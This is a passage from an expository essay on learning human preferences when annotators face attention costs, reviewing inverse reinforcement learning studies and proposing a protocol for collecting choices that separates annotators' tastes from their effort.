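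The closest evidence on pay again comes from tasks other than annotating chatbot answers. In *Attention and Social Learning*, participants with higher rewards spent 12 more seconds on each grid of coloured balls, and ten extra seconds were associated with a 3.2-percentage-point rise in accuracy. They also spent about a second less on each successive grid. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) likewise found that people who labelled techniques of social influence became faster with practice, while agreement rose slightly among experts and hardly changed among the others.

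*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) comes close to a rational inattention model of annotators. In one version, the annotator sets the noise level of her Bradley–Terry choices by weighing effort against expected pay. But she sets one level for the whole job, whereas a rationally inattentive annotator would adjust her attention to each pair.

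Horter and colleagues simulated how errors in labels can carry over into a trained chatbot. They took questions designed to provoke biases such as the gambler's fallacy and generated labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. With a fixed noise level, a learner infers from those odds a gap of $\ln 3\approx1.10$ in favour of the wrong answer. Chatbots trained in the standard way came to prefer biased answers. Because Horter and colleagues chose the share of biased labels, their results don't show whether real annotators err this often.

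## Building a preference learner that allows for attention costs

NIAS and NIAC are inequalities, so a computer can search for utilities and attention costs that satisfy them. Engineers have used such searches to build preference learners. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this approach as an alternative to standard inverse reinforcement learning, one that recovers a person's rewards and attention cost together.

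### Algorithms that search for utilities and costs together

Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak (2019), in *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior*, studied about 140,000 YouTube videos. They treated the viewers of each category of video as one decision maker. The state was whether a video had more than 10,000 views after a day. Each of the six possible actions paired a number of comments (many or few) with a balance of likes and dislikes (negative, neutral or positive). Utilities could differ between categories, but the categories under comparison had to share an attention cost function.

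The unknowns are the utility of each action in each state for each category. NIAS is linear in these utilities, but NIAC also contains maxima. Hoiles and colleagues handle the maxima with yes-or-no variables that record which action is best, so the search becomes a mixed-integer programme. Once the search has found utilities, a second set of linear inequalities gives the attention costs.

Forty-five of the 153 pairs of categories passed. These were all the pairs among ten of the 18 categories. Only two categories passed under the Shannon cost. The failures are hard to interpret because indifference between all six actions satisfies the inequalities as printed, so every pair should have passed unless the computation somehow excluded indifference.

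Hoiles and colleagues conclude that users prefer to comment on popular videos. But a video with more viewers will collect more comments even if each viewer is no more likely to leave one. In their data, comments rise almost in proportion to views.

They also report predicting commenting behaviour with 83 percent accuracy, but they count a prediction as correct if it is within two steps of the observed action on a scale from 1 to 6. Only 28 percent were exactly right. A rule that predicts many comments and a neutral balance for popular videos, and few comments and a positive balance for the rest, would have been exactly right in 13 of the 18 cases, although one could only be sure of choosing that rule with hindsight. Attention costs did improve the predictions. Without them, all 18 categories passed, but the mean squared error rose from 2.45 to 3.85.

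When many utilities satisfy the inequalities, a learner that has to act needs a rule for choosing one. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2020), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the solution that satisfies the inequalities by the widest margin, with a penalty on large values. They study people who gather evidence in steps, incur a cost at each step and decide when to stop, such as a web user deciding whether to click on an advertisement. The analyst sees the true state and the final action, but not the evidence. He needs data from several environments with different costs of mistakes, because he can only check that the strategy used in each environment does better there than the strategies used in the other environments would. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy report recovering the costs of mistakes with up to 95 percent accuracy.

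Another rule is to choose the sparsest solution, the one with as few large utilities as possible. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization for Interpretable Deep Image Classification*, applied it to neural networks that sort photographs into ten classes. For each network design, they compared 20 networks trained for different lengths of time. For one design, the estimated utility of recognising a truck was 119 times that of recognising a ship. When they made the learning steps shrink more slowly during training, recognising a ship had 12 times the estimated utility of recognising a truck. This reversal seems more likely to come from instability in the sparsest solution than from a real change in the networks' utilities. Yet models from the same family predicted the networks' accuracy on noisy data to within six percentage points, so a model can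 predict choices well even when its utilities mean very little.

A designer should therefore report the whole range of utilities that fit. Krishnamurthy makes a similar argument about choices under a budget in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*. But both rules are still in use, and *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) applies them to language models' choices.

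A designer who assumes a particular model of attention can fit its parameters directly. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) does this for a simulated driver who attends differently to ice, traffic cones and parked cars. A standard learner that assumed full attention could not reproduce 100 of this driver's journeys, even when it could adjust the rewards, the noise level, the rate of random errors and how much the driver cared about the future. So ignoring attention can make a learner's predictions wrong, as well as the utilities it infers.

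### Why hard decisions are informative

A learner also needs to observe decisions made under uncertainty. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) considers a doctor who treats a possible heart attack whenever its probability is at least $c$. Like the radiologist's cut-off of $1/(1+w)$, this cut-off shows how she weighs needless treatment against a missed heart attack. If every patient either clearly is or clearly isn't having a heart attack, all cut-offs between 0 and 1 lead to the same decisions, so no amount of data will reveal hers.

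To find $c$ to within $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough to observe

$$\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\varepsilon}$$

decisions, where $p_c$ measures how common patients near the cut-off are. If patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, $p_c$ is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find the cut-off to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence. If borderline patients are a tenth as common, it takes 738. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can do much better.

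Laidlaw and Russell also allow for a doctor who ignores some of the data, such as the heart tracing, but makes the best use of the rest. Under a further technical condition, the analyst can recover her cut-off without knowing what she ignores, but the number of decisions he needs then grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$. Her behavior is close to rational inattention, except that what she ignores doesn't depend on the stakes. They also assume that the analyst knows how likely a heart attack is, given everything in the patient's record.

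### A protocol for collecting choices

A designer could combine these ideas with economists' methods to collect data that separate annotators' preferences from their attention costs. The following protocol is meant to do this, though nobody appears to have tested it as a whole.

1. *Let the choice matter to the person who makes it.* An annotator could receive the answer she picks and use it in a later task. If she only earns a fixed bonus for agreeing with an expert, she has no reason to look harder when the difference between two answers matters more.
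2. *Include items of each type with known answers.* If a right answer pays $r$ and annotators find it with probability $p$, the Shannon formula gives $\lambda=r/\ln[p/(1-p)]$. These items should be neither trivial nor hopeless. With 400 answers, the standard error of $\lambda$ is about 25 percent of its value if accuracy is 60 percent, 11 percent if it is 75 percent and 8 percent if it is 92 percent. Above that it rises again.
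3. *Use at least three stakes, including zero.* The Shannon cost implies that the log odds of a right answer rise in a straight line with the stake. Any two points lie on a line, so it takes a third to test the prediction.
4. *Show some items in a second layout that is easier to read.* The layout is a cost shifter. It should change $\lambda$ but leave the estimated gap between two answers the same.
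5. *Vary the menus so that comparisons form loops, and include pairs that mix types.* The gaps around each loop should add up to zero, which tests whether the values of $\lambda$ for different types are on the same scale.
6. *Record what annotators expect.* The designer can randomise the order of the answers and tell annotators how often the longer one is better. Otherwise he may mistake their expectations for tastes.
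7. *Hold out some choices for testing.* These should include a whole stake, layout or menu. A learner with the wrong utilities may still predict choices well when nothing about attention has changed.

The unpaid items in the third step matter because annotators may enjoy being right. If being right is worth $w$ to them, the log odds are $(r+w)/\lambda$, which is still a straight line in $r$. Dean and Neligh's average accuracies at four stakes lie close to such a line, with a $w$ of about 158 points. So their students might have had either a steeply rising attention cost, as the fitted formulas suggest, or a Shannon cost and a strong liking for being right. On unpaid items, the line predicts 67 percent accuracy, while the steeper costs predict guessing.

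The next table applies the protocol to the short and long pairs of answers from the previous section. Known-answer items with a stake of 1 give $\lambda$ for each type. The last row shows the gap for an ordinary pair on which annotators split 60 to 40.

| | Short pairs | Long pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on known-answer items | 88% | 62% |
| Log odds | 2 | 0.5 |
| Estimated λ | 0.5 | 2 |
| Gap implied by a 60:40 split | 0.20 | 0.81 |

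A standard learner would infer equally strong preferences from the two splits. To check the larger gap, the designer could highlight where the long answers differ. If this raises accuracy on known-answer items to 73 percent, $\lambda$ falls to 1, and a gap of 0.81 should produce a split of 69 to 31. A different split would mean that the highlighting changed what annotators liked, or that the $\lambda$ measured on known-answer items doesn't apply to ordinary ones.

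The corrected gaps can also repair a wrong ranking. In Xing's example with answers A, B and C, the learner ranked B above A although A was better. The log odds were 0.4 for A over B, 2 for B over C and 0.4 for A over C. Multiplying each by its own $\lambda$ (2.5, 0.5 and 5) gives gaps of 1, 1 and 2, which are consistent and put A first.

The learner also needs a separate correction for annotators' expectations. In the earlier example, annotators who expected longer answers to be better picked the longer one at odds of 3 to 1 overall, and at 1.10 to 1 when the shorter was better. Subtracting the overall log odds from the log odds in the second case gives $\ln1.10-\ln3\approx-1$, which is the true gap when $\lambda$ is 1. The overall odds must come from the same mix of items, because they depend on how often annotators expect each kind of answer to be better.

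### Where the protocol could fail

Length is a poor cost shifter because annotators may like or dislike long answers for their own sake. The designer can measure this taste with a choice that takes little attention, by telling annotators that a long and a short answer contain the same information and asking which they would rather have. Their reasons matter too, since someone might want to keep a detailed answer but dislike having to read it now.

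Layout could also affect payoffs, for example if annotators find a page attractive. In Wang's example, a worker deciding whether to transcribe a five-minute interview has to think about whether she knows the vocabulary and can follow the accents before she can tell how hard it will be for her. A description that made this easier to judge would be a cost shifter, but a clearer recording would not, because it would make the work itself more pleasant.

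Annotators may recognise known-answer items and read them more carefully. If that raised accuracy on long pairs from 62 to 73 percent, the designer would estimate a $\lambda$ of 1 instead of 2, and a 60:40 split on an ordinary pair would imply a gap of 0.41 instead of 0.81. Hiding the known-answer items among the others removes this problem but lowers the expected bonus on each item. If one item in five pays a bonus of 1 and annotators can't tell which, the expected bonus is only 0.2, so dividing the full bonus by the log odds would make $\lambda$ five times too high. Annotators would also judge ordinary items with the bonus in mind, so those choices would no longer reflect only their own preferences. The designer could instead label the paid items and check whether people spend about as long on them as on similar ordinary ones.

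Differences between annotators cause a subtler error. Suppose half of them have $\lambda = 0.5$ and the other half have $\lambda = 4$. On known-answer items with a stake of 1, they are right 72 percent of the time on average, which implies a single $\lambda$ of 1.05. Using that value for everyone gives the following gaps.

| True gap | Share who prefer the better answer | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
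| 0.2 | 56% | 0.23 |
| 1 | 72% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 84% | 1.73 |

The estimate is right at the stake used for calibration but far too small for the largest gap, because the attentive half are already almost always right and the others improve slowly as the gap grows. The designer can fix this by estimating $\lambda$ separately for each annotator. With 60 known-answer items and 75 percent accuracy, the standard error is still about 27 percent of $\lambda$, so the designer should pull noisy individual estimates towards the group average.

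### What response times add

Websites can easily record how long people take to choose. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) reports that earlier work on a simpler learning problem needed much less data when it used response times as well as choices. The paper proposes a way to train reward models so that small errors in the model of response times do not bias the estimated rewards.

The usual model is drift diffusion, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches one of two boundaries. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) sets the boundaries at $\pm\tfrac12$ and assumes that the evidence drifts towards the better answer at a rate $v$ equal to the reward gap. The probability of choosing that answer and the average time taken are then

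$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-v}},\qquad \mathbb{E}[t]=\frac{\tanh(v/2)}{2v}.$$

If we score each choice of the better answer as 1 and each choice of the other as $-1$, the average score divided by the average time is exactly $2v$. This ratio helps most when people nearly always agree. As the gap rises from 6 to 8, the share choosing the better answer rises only from 99.8 to 99.97 percent, but the average time falls by a quarter.

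The difficulty is the assumption that drift equals the reward gap, since evidence may also accumulate slowly because the difference is hard to see. The true gap is 1 in both the short and long pairs, but the choices imply drifts of 2 and 0.5. If the model is otherwise right, the average times are 0.19 and 0.24, and dividing the average scores by twice these times gives the same two drifts. A learner that used response times would therefore repeat the Boltzmann learner's fourfold error, and the times would appear to confirm it independently. The model also leaves out the extra time it takes to read long answers.

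Fixed boundaries are a further problem, because a person who has more to gain may wait for stronger evidence. Higher stakes and a clearer layout should both make people more accurate, but higher stakes should slow them down and a clearer layout should speed them up. So if accuracy rises, the designer can use the change in response times to judge whether annotators tried harder or found the task easier. He still needs known-answer items to work out how much of the drift comes from the reward gap.

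### Whether attention costs belong in the objective

Once the designer has both utilities and attention costs, which of them the system should serve depends on who will do the reading. The tenant, for example, thinks A and B are equally likely to be the cheaper tariff, gains 10 from signing for the cheaper one and has a $\lambda$ of 9.1. A program that reads the price sheets and signs for her should maximise her utility before attention costs, because she no longer has to read the sheets herself. It can get her the full 10. If it imitated her choices instead, it would sign for the more expensive tariff a quarter of the time.

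On a comparison website, she does the reading herself, so her attention costs count. The next table shows what she gets under three designs, one of which requires her to study everything before choosing.

| Design | Accuracy | Expected payoff | Attention cost | Payoff minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original price sheets | 75% | 7.5 | 1.2 | 6.3 |
| Layout that halves λ | 90% | 9.0 | 1.7 | 7.3 |
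| Compulsory full reading | 100% | 10.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 |

A website designed only to maximise the quality of her choices would make reading compulsory, which is the worst design for her. Minimising her attention cost would also be a mistake, because the clearer layout helps her even though it raises that cost by making reading more worthwhile, so that she reads more.

Many systems do some of the reading and leave the rest to the person. If the program asks the tenant what she thinks of A's supplier before it signs, the effort of answering counts. If a chatbot writes a report for her, the learner should keep any dislike of length that comes from the effort of reading, but it should leave that dislike out if another program will read the report instead.

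A system that makes recommendations also changes the data it learns from. The tenant stops checking once she is more than 75 percent sure which tariff is cheaper. If she knows that the website's recommendations are right 80 percent of the time, and has no other information, she will follow all of them. A learner that took her agreement as evidence of her tastes would conclude that she always likes what it recommends. To keep learning about her preferences, it needs some choices she makes without a recommendation, or when she can already see the relevant facts.
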